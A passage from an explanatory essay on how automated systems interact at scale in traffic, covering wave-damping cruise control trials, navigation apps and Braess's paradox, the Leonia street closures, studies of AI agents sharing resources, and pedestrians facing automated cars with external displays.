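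The team hired more than 150 drivers, including students, security guards and delivery drivers, who took turns at the wheel. The team told them to stay in assigned lanes and to turn the system on whenever they were in them. As with ordinary cruise control, the drivers could take over at any time. The researchers first planned to send every car round the same loop, but they expected so many cars to form a queue at one exit that would spill back onto the motorway, so they split the fleet between two routes.

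In this arrangement, the planner suggested a speed, the in-car system could go slower to keep a safe distance, and the driver could overrule both. Giving the human the final decision is safer here than it was over Überlingen, because when a driver ignores the speed planner, usually the only effect is that its advice goes unused. If many drivers do this, the network loses its benefit but does not become more dangerous than ordinary traffic.

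### What the cameras recorded

The researchers needed data on everyone else's cars as well as their own, so they used 276 cameras on tall roadside poles, which covered about 6.4 km of the motorway. *I-24 MOTION* (2023), which describes this system, reports that nobody else in the United States was collecting such detailed tracks of every vehicle over several miles. Lee and colleagues estimated each vehicle's fuel use from its movements.

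The waves did not disappear, and the researchers had not expected so few controlled cars to remove them. The controllers were also often off, running 38 percent of the time on 16 November and 78 percent the next day. The team attributes the increase to drivers becoming more comfortable with the system and to more reliable delivery of traffic information.

The main account gives examples of the effect on traffic. At about 7:00 on 16 November, two cars with their controllers on weakened a wave. The wave grew again as four cars with their controllers off drove through it, and then several more cars with active controllers weakened it. At about 8:25 that morning, fuel use was unusually high on a stretch where all the controllers were off. The next day there was no similar cluster of cars with inactive controllers and no such large area of high fuel use.

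These examples fit the theory, but they may have other explanations. Drivers may turn a controller off because traffic has become difficult, in which case the wave explains the inactive controller rather than the reverse. The stretch with high fuel use also included a hill, where cars used more fuel on both days. A stronger test would be to turn the controllers on and off at random times and compare the traffic behind them.

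Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues (2023), in *Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers*, found that a single controlled car in one of the motorway's four lanes during the same test reduced variation in speed, both over time and between vehicles. One car can therefore smooth some of the traffic around it on an open motorway as well as on a closed circular track.

Researchers at Berkeley later put the energy saving for traffic near the controlled cars at 15 to 20 percent, according to a summary in brainai-pro's *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025). That would be a large saving for such a cheap change to existing cars, but the figure doesn't cover the motorway as a whole, and the same doubts about cause and effect apply.

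Most work since then has gone back to models. *Transferable Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Latent Embeddings and Dynamic Policy Adaptation* (2026) trains one automated car to damp oscillations in a simulated line of human drivers, and addresses the differences between simulation and real roads. *Coordinated Lane-Level Variable Speed Limits and Ramp Metering for Successive Weaving Segments* (2026) models speed limits that vary by lane. It assumes that connected automated cars always obey the limits and that human drivers obey them only partly. Given the 38 percent figure from Nashville, the assumption that automated cars always obey seems too optimistic for cars whose drivers can turn the automation off.

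### The gap that other drivers want

A car that damps waves has to let the gap ahead of it grow and shrink. Suppose the speed of the car ahead rises and falls by 5 metres a second around its average in a 40-second cycle. If the controlled car holds the average speed exactly, its gap varies by about 32 metres in each direction. On a motorway, unlike on a single-lane circle, another driver may move into that space. The controlled car then has to drop back to restore a safe gap, which slows the drivers behind it and can start a new wave. Stern and colleagues warned that large gaps could encourage lane changes and reduce the benefit.

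Designers have tried several ways to deal with drivers cutting in front of controlled cars. The CIRCLES cars that accepted acceleration requests had a separate mode that gently restored the gap after another driver cut in. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) added lane changes based on real data to its simulator. *Virtual Rings on Highways* (2022) proposed that controlled cars should respond to the traffic behind them as well as ahead, and suggested that drivers would be less likely to overtake a car controlled partly for their benefit. That is plausible, but the analysis covered a single lane and left overtaking for later research.

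The driver of the controlled car gets little of the benefit. If that car saved as much fuel as the average car in run A, the other 20 drivers received about 95 percent of the total saving. The driver would also have other cars cutting in ahead. At 90 km/h with a 2-second gap, each cut-in delays the driver by a little over two seconds, so ten add up to less than half a minute. The delay may feel much longer, and an annoyed driver can choose a shorter gap or turn the system off. This is a small example of the conflict between private and collective benefit that also affects navigation apps.

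The Nashville test does not show whether ordinary owners would accept such a system, because the team hired and trained its drivers. Guiding the driver may be an alternative to controlling the car. *Haptic Shared Control for Dissipating Phantom Traffic Jams* (2022) tested guidance that drivers could feel through the controls, using a simulated ring with 21 cars. This keeps the driver involved in controlling the car, but drivers can presumably still close the gap to the car ahead if they want to.

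Regulators could require new cruise-control systems to be string stable rather than leave the choice to owners. Buyers have little reason to demand string stability, since they cannot feel the effect on cars far behind them during a test drive. Testing for it would be fairly easy because, as Gunter, Janssen and colleagues point out, when all the cars in a line behave alike, researchers can tell whether the whole line is stable from how one car follows another. Researchers can therefore predict some effects on a network by studying a single pair, as long as the pair is two cars and not a driver and a car. Real traffic mixes many car models with human drivers who change lanes, so regulators would still need road tests to measure how much the requirement helped.

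## Navigation apps: advice that suits each driver and can slow the city

Drivers across a city affect one another through the roads they choose, because each car adds to the traffic on its road. Many drivers now use a navigation app to help them choose. Driver and app form a small joint cognitive system. The driver sets the destination, the app works out a route from traffic data that no driver could collect alone, and the driver decides whether to follow it.

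Navigation apps work well when each pair of driver and app is considered separately. In *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps*, Arora, Li and colleagues (2021) simulated traffic in Salt Lake City and estimated that the app's users save 6.5 percent of their travel time and 1.7 percent of their carbon dioxide emissions. For users the app diverted from their original route, the savings were 12.5 and 3.4 percent. Most of the researchers worked for Google, and they used traffic conditions from the Covid-19 pandemic. They expected greater emissions savings once congestion returned, but that depends on how many other drivers get similar advice.

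### A new road that makes every trip longer

In 1968 the mathematician Dietrich Braess showed that adding a road to a network can slow everyone down. In the usual example, 4,000 drivers travel from a suburb to the city each morning by one of two routes. The northern route starts with a narrow bridge, which takes T/100 minutes to cross when T cars use it, and continues on a wide road that always takes 45 minutes. The southern route starts with its own 45-minute wide road and ends with a narrow bridge like the northern one. The drivers split evenly, so each trip takes 2,000/100 + 45 = 65 minutes, and nobody can save time by switching.

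The city then opens a link from the end of the first bridge to the start of the second, so short that crossing it takes no time. Even with all 4,000 cars on it, a bridge takes only 40 minutes, so it is always faster than the 45-minute road. Everyone therefore takes both bridges, and the trip lasts 40 + 40 = 80 minutes. A driver who went back to an old route would need 40 + 45 = 85 minutes. Each driver now spends 15 minutes more a day on the trip than before the link opened, even though each has chosen the fastest route available.

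Researchers call it selfish routing when each driver takes the quickest route available without considering the delay this causes others. Traffic settles into a Wardrop equilibrium, in which no driver can shorten their trip by changing only their own route.

Now suppose the link is a route through back streets that only app users know about. If m drivers have the app, they all take the link, and the others split evenly between the old routes. Each bridge then carries 2,000 + m/2 cars.

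| Share of drivers with the app | App users' trip (minutes) | Other drivers' trip | Average trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 65 | 65 |
| 12.5% | 45 | 67.5 | 64.7 |
| 25% | 50 | 70 | 65 |
| 50% | 60 | 75 | 67.5 |
| 75% | 70 | 80 | 72.5 |
| 100% | 80 | – | 80 |

At every stage, drivers with the app arrive sooner than those without it, so everyone has a reason to get it. But the average trip is shortest when only 500 people have the app. Once more than 25 percent of drivers have it, the average driver is worse off than if the app did not exist. Above 62.5 percent, the app's users are worse off too. A test comparing drivers with and without the app on the same morning would favour the app in every row.

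The price of anarchy is the average trip time under selfish routing divided by the best possible average. Here it is 80/64.7, or about 1.24. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved in 2002 that it cannot exceed 4/3 when delays rise linearly with traffic. Real delays rise more steeply once a road is nearly full, so this limit does not apply to a congested city. According to Route Fifty's *The Perfect Selfishness of Mapping Apps* (2018), drivers used to be less able to act selfishly because most of them knew only the motorways and main roads. Not knowing the other roads had much the same effect as closing the link.

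Better traffic information does not remove the problem. In *Braess' paradox in the age of traffic information*, Bittihn and Schadschneider (2020) simulated drivers who chose routes based on either their own past trips or the kind of information modern apps provide. The paradox could still occur in both cases.

### When more information hurts the people who get it

In *Informational Braess' Paradox*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2016) asked the narrower question of whether drivers who learn about extra roads can end up worse off when nobody else learns anything. They showed that this can happen. One of their examples is adapted here, scaled up to 4,250 drivers and with invented road names. Two roads lead from the suburb to a junction, two more lead from the junction to the city, and a bypass runs the whole way.

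| Road | Minutes with T cars on it | Cars before | Cars after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hill Street, to the junction | T/200 | 1,000 | 1,500 |
| Main road, to the junction | 7.5 + T/100 | 750 | 0 |
| Bridge, junction to city | T/75 | 750 | 1,500 |
| Tunnel, junction to city | 20 | 1,000 | 0 |
| Bypass | T/100 | 2,500 | 2,750 |

At first, 3,250 drivers know the main road, the bridge and the bypass, while the other 1,000 know Hill Street, the tunnel and the bypass. Every trip takes 25 minutes. An app then shows Hill Street to the larger group, and some of them switch to it. Hill Street slows down, so the smaller group moves to the bypass, which most of the larger group is still using. Every trip now takes 27.5 minutes, including trips by the drivers who were shown Hill Street.

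Acemoglu and colleagues proved exactly which road layouts rule this out. A layout is safe if every route contains at least one road that no other route uses, as when several separate roads run side by side. A chain of such layouts is also safe. In the example, the roads before and after the junction would form a safe chain without the bypass. The bypass joins them into a single layout, in which every road on the route over Hill Street and the bridge is also used by another route.

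If everyone else already knows every road and the last group learns them all at once, it is enough to meet a looser condition, that no two routes use the same road in opposite directions. Braess's link violates even this condition, since drivers could in principle cross it either way.

Few real road networks meet the stricter condition, and Acemoglu and colleagues conclude that the paradox is hard to rule out in practice. But the theorem shows only that an unsafe layout has some combination of delays and drivers that produces the paradox. A given city may never have that combination, so the theorem can't be used to estimate how often the paradox happens.

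### Six routing services in three Italian cities

Simulations with real street maps give a better idea of the size of the effect. Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues (2024), in *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services*, rebuilt the morning rush hour in Florence, Milan and Rome from the GPS records of private cars. They requested routes from Bing Maps, Google Maps, Mapbox and three versions of TomTom, then raised the share of drivers following a service from 0 to 100 percent in steps of ten percentage points. They ran each step ten times, choosing the drivers at random each time.

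In light traffic, emissions usually fell as more drivers used the apps. In heavy traffic, the results depended on the city. In Milan, Google Maps and the TomTom services cut carbon dioxide by 19 to 22 percent when everyone followed them. In Florence, emissions were lowest when 70 to 80 percent of drivers used a service. In Rome, the share of users that minimized emissions ranged from 20 percent for Bing Maps to 70 percent for TomTom's eco-routing, which weighs fuel use against travel time. At higher shares, four of the six services raised Rome's emissions above the level with no app, by 0.5 percent for TomTom's fastest routes, 2.2 percent for Google Maps, 4.6 percent for Mapbox and 9.1 percent for Bing Maps.

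Cornacchia and colleagues attribute this to drivers receiving similar advice. When everyone followed a service, drivers used up to 14 percent fewer road segments than when nobody did. The services moved traffic onto major roads with spare capacity in Milan, but onto roads that were already busy in Rome. Tests on an artificial grid of streets helped isolate the cause. With a single stream of cars, emissions kept falling as more drivers took the fastest route. With two streams that crossed in the middle, the improvement levelled off, as it had in the real cities.

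The researchers gave simulated drivers without an app imperfect routes by multiplying the expected time on each road by a random number between 1 and 5, so a two-minute street could look like a ten-minute one. Drivers who misjudge roads that badly will spread out over many streets and waste fuel. This assumption may therefore explain part of the benefit when few drivers use an app, and part of the loss of route variety as more do. The results were similar, however, with milder and stronger errors. The navigation services gave routes for typical traffic and could not react to queues in the simulation. Live data might spread drivers out again, or might send them all to the same alternative.

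More recent studies of eco-routing reach similar conclusions. *The Evolution of Eco-routing under Population Growth* (2026) models six US cities. It treats one driver's saving as negligible for the city but finds that widespread use shifts congestion considerably. *Routing Around the Queue* (2026) tests an eco-routing system on a simulated network with two routes and finds that its effectiveness depends on how congested the roads are.

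The clearest measured benefit of a navigation app comes from people who stop driving. In *Navigating Change*, Jerch, La Nauze and Peng (2026) used the staggered rollout of live bus and train tracking in Google Maps across 128 public transport systems to measure its effect. Three years after a system gained tracking, its ridership per person was 14 percent higher, and surveys showed commuters giving up car trips. The effect was largest in the most complicated systems. Each passenger who leaves the car at home because of the app also frees some road space for others.

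### Leonia closes its streets

In the Italian simulations, the apps moved traffic towards main roads. Residents of some towns complain that apps do the opposite, sending drivers through quiet streets whenever a highway jams. Both can be true, because a small share of a highway's traffic is a lot for a side street.

Leonia, New Jersey, is about a mile west of the George Washington Bridge, and drivers had used it as a detour for decades. By 2018, apps were steering thousands of cars a day through the town, according to WNYC's *New Jersey Suburb Closes Roads to Out-of-Towners* (2018). The police chief blamed apps like Waze. That January, Leonia closed most of its streets to non-residents during rush hours, with a penalty of $200 or up to 15 days in jail. Waze updated its app to reflect the closures, the chief told the Butler Eagle.

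Residents and merchants in neighbouring Englewood opposed the closures, the Daily Voice reported. Jacqueline Rosa, a lawyer whose commute ran through Leonia, sued within days, and the state transport department later joined the case. On 30 August 2018 the court struck the rules down because they affected a state road and the town had not obtained state approval (Bariso, 2018, *Rosa v. Borough of Leonia*). The judge also told the town to take down its signs and notify the apps, according to CBS News.

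Leonia tried again with rules covering about 55 listed streets for nine hours a day. The state's transport commissioner rejected the rules without a full review, and an appeal court sent them back to the commissioner in *In re Leonia Borough Ordinance Numbers 2018-15, 2018-14, and 2018-17* (2020). The commissioner then reviewed the evidence and rejected them again. The same court upheld that decision in *In re Borough of Leonia Ordinance Numbers 2018-14, 2018-15, and 2018-17* (2022). The state's traffic counts had indicated that drivers leaving the highways to cut through town did not cause Leonia's rush-hour traffic patterns, and the town was still relying on a report from 1998.

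The courts settled a conflict between a town and a state over who controls the streets. No app company was a party, and the rulings did not decide what routes an app may recommend. Waze could follow either the town's closures or the judge's order, because each only changed which streets its map showed as open.

### Closures, tolls, shared data and routing for the whole network

In Braess's example, closing the link brings every trip back to 65 minutes. A real closure is harder to judge, because the street also serves people who live on it, and the displaced traffic may end up in the next town. A town can instead make its streets slow enough that apps avoid them. Kelcie Ralph, a planning researcher at Rutgers University, recommended narrower streets, one-way systems and barriers that divert traffic, according to *Leonia's ban on commuter traffic along local roads* (2018).

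*POTs* (2018) calculated how well this might work. In its model, Waze starts sending cars through Leonia as soon as the highway takes longer than the four minutes needed to cross town. If Leonia could add up to 75 percent to the travel time on selected streets, the diversion would not start until highway traffic had slowed to 19 mph (31 km/h), but residents would have to drive on the slower streets too.

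A toll lets some drivers keep using the link. Suppose everyone values time at 20 cents a minute and the city charges $4.50, which is worth 22.5 minutes. The 500 drivers who pay arrive in 45 minutes and the rest take 67.5, so the two groups are equally well off once the toll is counted. The average trip falls to 64.7 minutes, but everyone is slightly worse off than before the link opened, when trips took 65 minutes and there was no toll. Drivers are better off than before only if the city returns the money, about 56 cents per driver per day. Real drivers also differ in what they can afford, so richer people would tend to get the quick route.

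An app could get the same result without charging by sending a different eighth of its users over the link each day. This would save only about 20 seconds per trip compared with closing the link, but routing for the whole network should save more where the extra roads are more useful. Arora and Kreidieh (2026), in *The power of collaboration*, report that such routing in navigation apps improves network efficiency, and compare it to how aviation manages airspace. *An LLM-Powered Cooperative Framework for Large-Scale Multi-Vehicle Navigation* (2025) found less congestion at the busiest spots in a simulation of New York than with a standard shortest-path method, but this is a weak comparison because apps already take traffic into account.

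Drivers might not cooperate. On seven days out of eight, the app would recommend a route 22.5 minutes slower than the one reserved for someone else, and a driver who found out might stop trusting it. Cornacchia and colleagues assume that services optimise each request separately because they cannot enforce or predict drivers' compliance. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (2025) presents an algorithm that steers simulated users towards better collective results, but cautions that its model does not apply directly to people.

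Competition makes the problem worse. If two apps have 2,000 users each and only one app keeps its users off the link, those users take 75 minutes while the other app's users take 60, so the first app would soon lose customers. Airlines avoid this problem with collision-avoidance equipment because regulators impose the same rule on all of them. Routing for the whole network would probably need something similar.

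The other remedies work better when the apps share their data with cities, although sharing does not itself change any driver's incentives. Techdirt's *Why Navigation Apps, Working Properly, Can Make Traffic Flows Worse* (2019) points out that city engineers, who lack the apps' data, plan with older models in which quiet streets are expected to stay quiet. A city needs to know where the apps are sending people before it can set a sensible toll. Leonia and the state disagreed about how many drivers were cutting through the town, and records of the routes the apps recommended could have helped settle the question.

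### One AI agent each, or one for everyone

People are starting to give AI agents other tasks that draw on a shared resource. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) compared giving each user a separate agent with having one agent serve everyone. They tested five AI models on 77 scenarios in four settings. Researchers shared an overnight computing budget, programmers shared the machines that test code before a release, patients sought urgent appointments at a fully booked clinic, and groups placed a joint food order or booked a trip.

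Separate agents did worse than a single agent in every setting, even when they could message one another. With Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, the separate agents achieved 30 percent of the best possible value from the computing budget, against 64 percent for the single agent. The figures were 81 and 92 percent for the software release, and about 71 and 84 percent for the clinic. In the group orders and bookings, where one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish, the single agent honoured it about twice as often as the separate agents did.

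The causes differed between tasks. In the computing task, many agents never acted. With Claude Sonnet 5, the share that did anything fell from 66 percent in groups of four to 10 percent in groups of sixteen. In the group orders, the request almost always went out to the agent that placed the order, but in a third to a half of cases that agent committed before it had seen the message. With Opus 5, preventing checkout until the agent had read its messages fixed 73 percent of previously failed runs, compared with 46 percent from rerunning them unchanged. Putting one agent in charge of checkout barely helped, although a lead agent helped a good deal with the computing budget. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the separate agents to 95 percent, above the single agent.

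None of the settings involved traffic, and these failures differ from Braess's paradox. The agents lost value because they failed to act, missed messages or set the wrong priorities, so better instructions could help. Braess's drivers act immediately on accurate information and still lose 15 minutes, and advice can help them only if it asks some drivers to accept a slower trip than they could have had. The single agent could also see every user's request and decide among them. A navigation app that answers each of its millions of users separately is more like millions of separate agents that make choices the same way.

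Another experiment, in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), comes closer to that situation. Groups of nine agents saw the same record of a resource and had to decide whether to use it. With OpenAI's Sol, a group completed 6 of 8 jobs on average. The average fell to 5.1 when the researchers gave every agent in a group the same number, but rose to 7.25 when each agent got a different number. The agents asked for the resource about equally often in both cases, so the gain came from how the requests were spread across groups. Google's Gemini also improved with different numbers, while Anthropic's Haiku made the same choice whatever numbers it received. A navigation service could try varying its advice among drivers making the same trip, as long as the alternatives were nearly as quick.

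## Pedestrians facing several automated cars at once

At a crossing without a traffic light, pedestrians and cars come within metres of each other, with a few seconds to settle who goes first. The pedestrian in the earlier example has to settle this with two cars at once, one of which has no driver.

### How a pedestrian and a driver settle who goes first

Pedestrians mainly watch how the car moves. Crossing two 3.5-metre lanes takes about five seconds at a normal walking pace, and a car at 50 km/h covers about 70 metres in that time. A pedestrian can cross if the car is farther away than that, but otherwise has to judge whether it is slowing down. *Pedestrian interaction with multiple highly automated vehicles* (Wilbrink and Oehl, 2026) points out that human drivers give hints by braking early, adjusting their speed slightly or edging forward. When the movement is unclear, as it often is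 in slow traffic, people look for eye contact or a wave.

A driverless car has no driver to make eye contact with pedestrians or gesture to them. Its movements can also be harder to read, because automated cars tend to brake later and more smoothly than people do. Tran, Parker and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Impact of Interconnected External Interfaces in Autonomous Vehicles*, interviewed 32 people who had crossed a virtual street in front of such cars. Without any signal from the car, 18 of them felt unsafe, either because they did not know whether it had detected them or because they feared that it would drive off again. Eleven wondered whether it had stopped for them or for some other reason, such as a fault.

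### Displays on the outside of the car

Engineers have tried to replace the driver's signals with external displays, called external human-machine interfaces. Designs include text, symbols, sounds and images projected onto the road, but most research has used light bands. These are usually cyan or turquoise, colours with no fixed meaning in traffic. Some displays describe what the car is doing ("Braking", "Driving"), while others instruct the pedestrian ("Walk", "Stop").

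Wilbrink and Oehl cite a series of studies in which light bands on automated cars made people feel safer and start crossing sooner. However, Wintersberger, Dey and Löcken (2023) acknowledged in *Interaction between automated vehicles and other road users* that many studies used one pedestrian and one approaching car. *Scoping Out the Scalability Issues of Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (2023) drew on 54 papers to identify seven problems that arise with more road users. The two most relevant here are that people may not know whom a signal is for or which cars it covers.

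### A signal meant for somebody else

Everyone near an automated car can see its light band, so pedestrians may not know whom its message is for. A 2020 survey by Debargha Dey and colleagues found that only nine of 70 display designs made this reasonably clear. Tran, Parker and colleagues (2024) describe several experiments on the effects of this ambiguity in *Evaluating Autonomous Vehicle External Communication Using a Multi-Pedestrian VR Simulator*.

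Dietrich and colleagues had an automated car signal to a virtual pedestrian on the far side of the road. When the signal light was not aimed in a particular direction, participants tended to think it was meant for them. Dey and colleagues placed a virtual pedestrian 10 metres away on the participant's pavement and compared four displays. The displays generally made participants more willing to cross, even when the car was stopping for the other person. The most effective design also projected a zebra crossing onto the road. Mark Colley and colleagues compared nine designs on a simulated four-lane street, with virtual pedestrians 5 metres to the participant's left and right. Participants felt less safe and were less willing to cross when the car drove past them and stopped for the person on the right.

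*Scaling up Automated Vehicles’ eHMI Communication Designs to Interactions with Multiple Pedestrians* (Wilbrink, Nuttelmann and Oehl, 2021), an online video study, also found that people crossed more often and felt more directly addressed when a light band showed the car's intention. This works well with one pedestrian, but with three, all of them may feel addressed even though the car is stopping for only one.

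The other pedestrians in these studies were computer figures. In their multi-pedestrian experiment, Tran and colleagues put pairs of real people in the same virtual street, with 25 participants in all. They compared no display with three kinds: a light band and projected crossing on the car, red and green lights in the kerb beside each person, and smart glasses that showed a crossing or a warning. All three made the message clearer than no display did, but the signals on the car sometimes left people uncertain, while the kerb lights and glasses were often more direct. Without a clear signal, participants often based their decision on what the other person did, so one pedestrian's mistake could lead the other into the road.

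Kerb lights and glasses also have drawbacks. A city would have to install and maintain the lights, and glasses help only the people who wear them.

### A second car that does not stop

Road-safety engineers have long known that it is dangerous for a driver to stop and wave a pedestrian across when a car in the next lane does not stop. An external display (eHMI) on an automated car can create the same danger. Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Are eHMIs always helpful?*, tested this in virtual reality with 45 people aged 20 to 28, nearly all of them postgraduates. The participants faced two lanes of automated cars travelling at 14.4 km/h, four seconds apart. The cars in only one lane yielded. In each lane, the cars had either no display, a display with text describing the car, or a display with text instructing the pedestrian.

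Participants waited less time when cars in only one lane had displays than when no car had one. The average wait was 11.7 seconds with no displays, 8.9 seconds when only cars in the near lane displayed what they were doing, and 9.5 seconds when only cars in the far lane did. If the two savings had added up, displays in both lanes would have cut the wait to about 6.7 seconds, but it was 15 seconds. Testing each pair separately cannot measure this kind of interaction between pairs, which here added more than 8 seconds.

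The participants also crossed with less time to spare when there were displays in both lanes, so their longer wait may not just mean more care. With no displays, an average of 2.6 seconds passed between a pedestrian leaving the near lane's danger area and the next car reaching it. With displays in both lanes, the average was 1.2 to 1.9 seconds, depending on the combination. Ye and colleagues count anything below 1.5 seconds as a serious conflict.

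They also counted how many participants each combination misled. A participant counted as misled if they looked only briefly at the cars that were not yielding and waited only briefly before stepping in front of them. The thresholds for "briefly" came from comparable trials in which the yielding cars had no display.

| Yielding cars show | Other cars show | Misled when the near lane did not yield (of 45) | Misled when the far lane did not yield (of 45) |
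|---|---|---|---|
| "Walk" | Nothing | 24 | 19 |
| "Walk" | "Stop" | 21 | 2 |
| "Walk" | "Driving" | 4 | 2 |
| "Braking" | Nothing | 5 | 7 |
| "Braking" | "Stop" | 5 | 14 |
| "Braking" | "Driving" | 3 | 13 |

The worst results came when the far car showed "Walk" while the near car kept going, and a "Stop" sign on the near car hardly helped. Displays that described the car were safer than instructions in most combinations, but not when the near lane yielded and both lanes had displays. The whole pattern is hard to explain with one cause, and short looks and waits are not the same as collisions. Participants rated the instructions as more useful and satisfying than the descriptions, so a carmaker that asked its customers would probably choose instructions, even though they produced the worst results.

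Wilbrink and Oehl reached a more favourable result with 40 people in a virtual shared space (a street with few formal rules), where one automated car approached from each side. They compared no display, a light band, smart glasses, and the band and glasses together. The glasses showed a car's planned path on the road and a white line where it would stop. Both the band and the glasses made people feel safer and start crossing sooner, and the glasses had the larger effect. These benefits held whether both cars yielded or only one. However, the study measured starting times and ratings of safety, effort and clarity, which would not reveal whether a participant felt safe because they had neglected the second car.

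### Displays linked between cars

If a display misleads because it covers only one car, the cars could coordinate their messages first. Tran and colleagues tested this on a two-lane virtual road, where the near car stopped and projected a zebra crossing. With unlinked displays, the crossing was green immediately, regardless of what the cars in the far lane were doing, while with linked displays it stayed red until the far lane was safe too. Each participant crossed nine times, three with each kind of display and three with none. The researchers explained linked displays to half the participants beforehand.

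Participants felt safer with either display than with none, but collisions did not fall. There were 7 without displays, 10 with unlinked displays and 12 with linked ones, out of 96 crossings each, and all of them happened in the far lane. The differences are small enough to be due to chance. Three people said they had misread the unlinked display. Two thought the green crossing covered the whole street. The third had learned about linked displays beforehand and so assumed these cars were linked too.

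The red crossing confused people because a zebra crossing means they can walk and red means they can't. One participant would not cross even the first half of the road, while another walked across without thinking much about the colour. A better symbol might fix this. It would be harder to get cars from rival makers to exchange data reliably and to let one car signal on behalf of the rest. Airliners' collision-avoidance units have common standards for this, which cars lack. A display that signals that the far lane is safe to cross also has to be right about any human drivers in it.

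### A wrong signal after eighteen correct ones

*External Human–Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* (Kaleefathullah, Merat and colleagues, 2020) tested how people respond when a reliable display fails. Sixty people took part in a walk-in simulator at the University of Leeds, where they could see their own bodies on a virtual one-lane street. In each of 50 trials, a single automated car came round a corner at 48 km/h. The researchers told participants that a pulsing light band meant the car was yielding, and that a car without the light might or might not yield.

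The light was correct 18 times, but in the 37th trial it came on and the car kept its speed. Of the 53 people in the main analysis, 19 were on the road when the car passed. The light had come on when the car was 38 metres from the pedestrian and less than three seconds away. Crossing the lane took about three seconds, so even someone who set off at once would have been in danger. Trust fell sharply in that trial and recovered immediately afterwards to almost its earlier level. When the light was wrong again in the last trial, 5 of the 53 were on the road.

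All five people who stepped out were in the group whose light normally came on one second after the car began to brake. Nobody stepped out in the group whose light came on one second before braking began. Kaleefathullah and colleagues suggest that the second group had time to check whether the car was really slowing, and had learned from the first failure that they should check. They acknowledge that this is a guess and that they had expected the opposite result.

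By the rule of thumb for failure-free trials, after 18 correct signals a person can be 95 percent confident only that the display fails less than about one time in six. The participants had a better reason to trust it, because the researchers had told them what it meant, and this probably led more of them to step out. But the maker of a real car would presumably tell people the same thing. Even a working display can mislead people, because a car that lights up for a pedestrian farther down the road gives a false signal to everyone it passes on the way.

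### The crossing game

The danger so far comes from pedestrians who expect a car to yield when it will not. *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities* (Millard-Ball, 2018) examines what happens if cars always yield. It treats crossing as a game of chicken, in which each side does better if the other gives way and both lose badly if neither does. In the invented scores below, which list the pedestrian's result first, waiting loses 5 points and a collision loses 100,000.

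| | Car yields | Car goes |
|---|---|---|
| **Pedestrian walks** | 0, −5 | −100,000, −100,000 |
| **Pedestrian waits** | −5, −5 | −5, 0 |

Let q be the probability that the car goes. The pedestrian loses 100,000q on average by walking and 5 by waiting, so walking is better only if q is below 1 in 20,000. Few human drivers yield that reliably, and pedestrians usually wait. If a maker programs its cars always to yield, q is zero and the pedestrian does better by walking every time.

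If ten pedestrians per kilometre step out in front of an automated car and each delays it by five seconds, a kilometre that took 120 seconds at 30 km/h takes 170, and the car's average speed drops to 21 km/h. In *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* (2016), Millard-Ball imagined the centres of Manhattan and San Francisco gridlocked in 2050. According to UC Santa Cruz, Millard-Ball also thinks automated cars may help neighbourhoods become more pedestrian-oriented, although their slowness in cities may put off buyers.

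The model works only if pedestrians know which cars drive themselves, as The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* noted. Suppose one car in ten has a human driver, and human drivers fail to stop one time in 100. If the pedestrian cannot tell the cars apart, q is 1 in 1,000, which is twenty times too high to make walking worthwhile. No car can always yield, either, because at 50 km/h it needs about 14 metres to stop under hard braking. Stepping out closer than that is dangerous whatever the software does.

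Evidence from real streets is mixed. Activists in San Francisco immobilised robotaxis in 2023 by putting traffic cones on their bonnets, and in 2024 men stood in front of a Waymo robotaxi to harass the woman inside. These people knew that the car would not drive at them. But in December 2024 Geoffrey Fowler, a columnist for The Washington Post, reported that Waymo's cars often failed to stop for him at a marked crossing, so the assumption that they always yield was wrong there. These individual reports cannot show whether ordinary pedestrians have changed their habits or whether traffic has slowed. In an earlier trial of slow automated shuttles on a Dutch campus, pedestrians were more cautious than the game predicts. According to the review *eHMI*, they felt safe near the shuttles but were wary of crossing in front of them away from a marked crossing.

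Some pedestrians already seem to have the expectation the game is based on. In the linked-display experiment, participants attributed 10 of the 29 collisions to assumptions about how the cars would behave, in particular that automated cars would always stop or slow down for them.

The rule that automated cars always yield to pedestrians sets precedence in advance, like the rule that pilots obey the collision-avoidance system over the air traffic controller. It should prevent many collisions if everyone knows it. But pedestrians can save a few seconds each time by stepping out in front of a car, whereas pilots have nothing to gain from provoking an advisory. To keep traffic moving safely, a city might need more traffic signals, or enforcement against people who deliberately block cars.

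### Whether the car's movement is enough

Some researchers think the displays are unnecessary. In 2016 Dirk Rothenbücher and colleagues hid a driver in a car-seat costume and sent the car through a crosswalk and a traffic circle. The car had no display, but the 67 people in the study generally dealt with it smoothly even though it seemed driverless, except when it moved into the crosswalk just as they were about to step out. Dylan Moore and colleagues made a similar case in 2019. *Designing Wearable Augmented Reality Concepts to Support Scalability in Autonomous Vehicle-Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) quotes their warning that many displays could turn crossing into "an analytical process".

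There is a good case for this view when several cars are present, because a car's braking is evidence about that car alone. Braking is also hard to fake, since a car that is slowing down really is becoming less dangerous. Ye and colleagues measured longer waits with displays in both lanes, which also supports the worry about clutter. However, movement reveals little once cars are crawling or standing still, which is when people most want to know whether they have been noticed. A sensible compromise would be for automated cars to brake early and visibly, and to use displays only to confirm what their movement already shows, though pedestrians would still have to check each lane separately.

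### Standards, and results from virtual streets

Standards bodies have started with a simpler message, that a car is driving itself, and SAE's recommended practice J3134 covers lamps that signal this. In September 2024, Tran and colleagues described J3134 and the United Nations' recommendations on external displays as ongoing work, and reported that Mercedes had received approval to test turquoise lamps on California freeways. In January 2026, Ye and colleagues still treated standardisation as a future task. Such a lamp would not show whom the car is yielding to, but it would let pedestrians recognise an automated car, which they need to do to exploit it in the way Millard-Ball describes.

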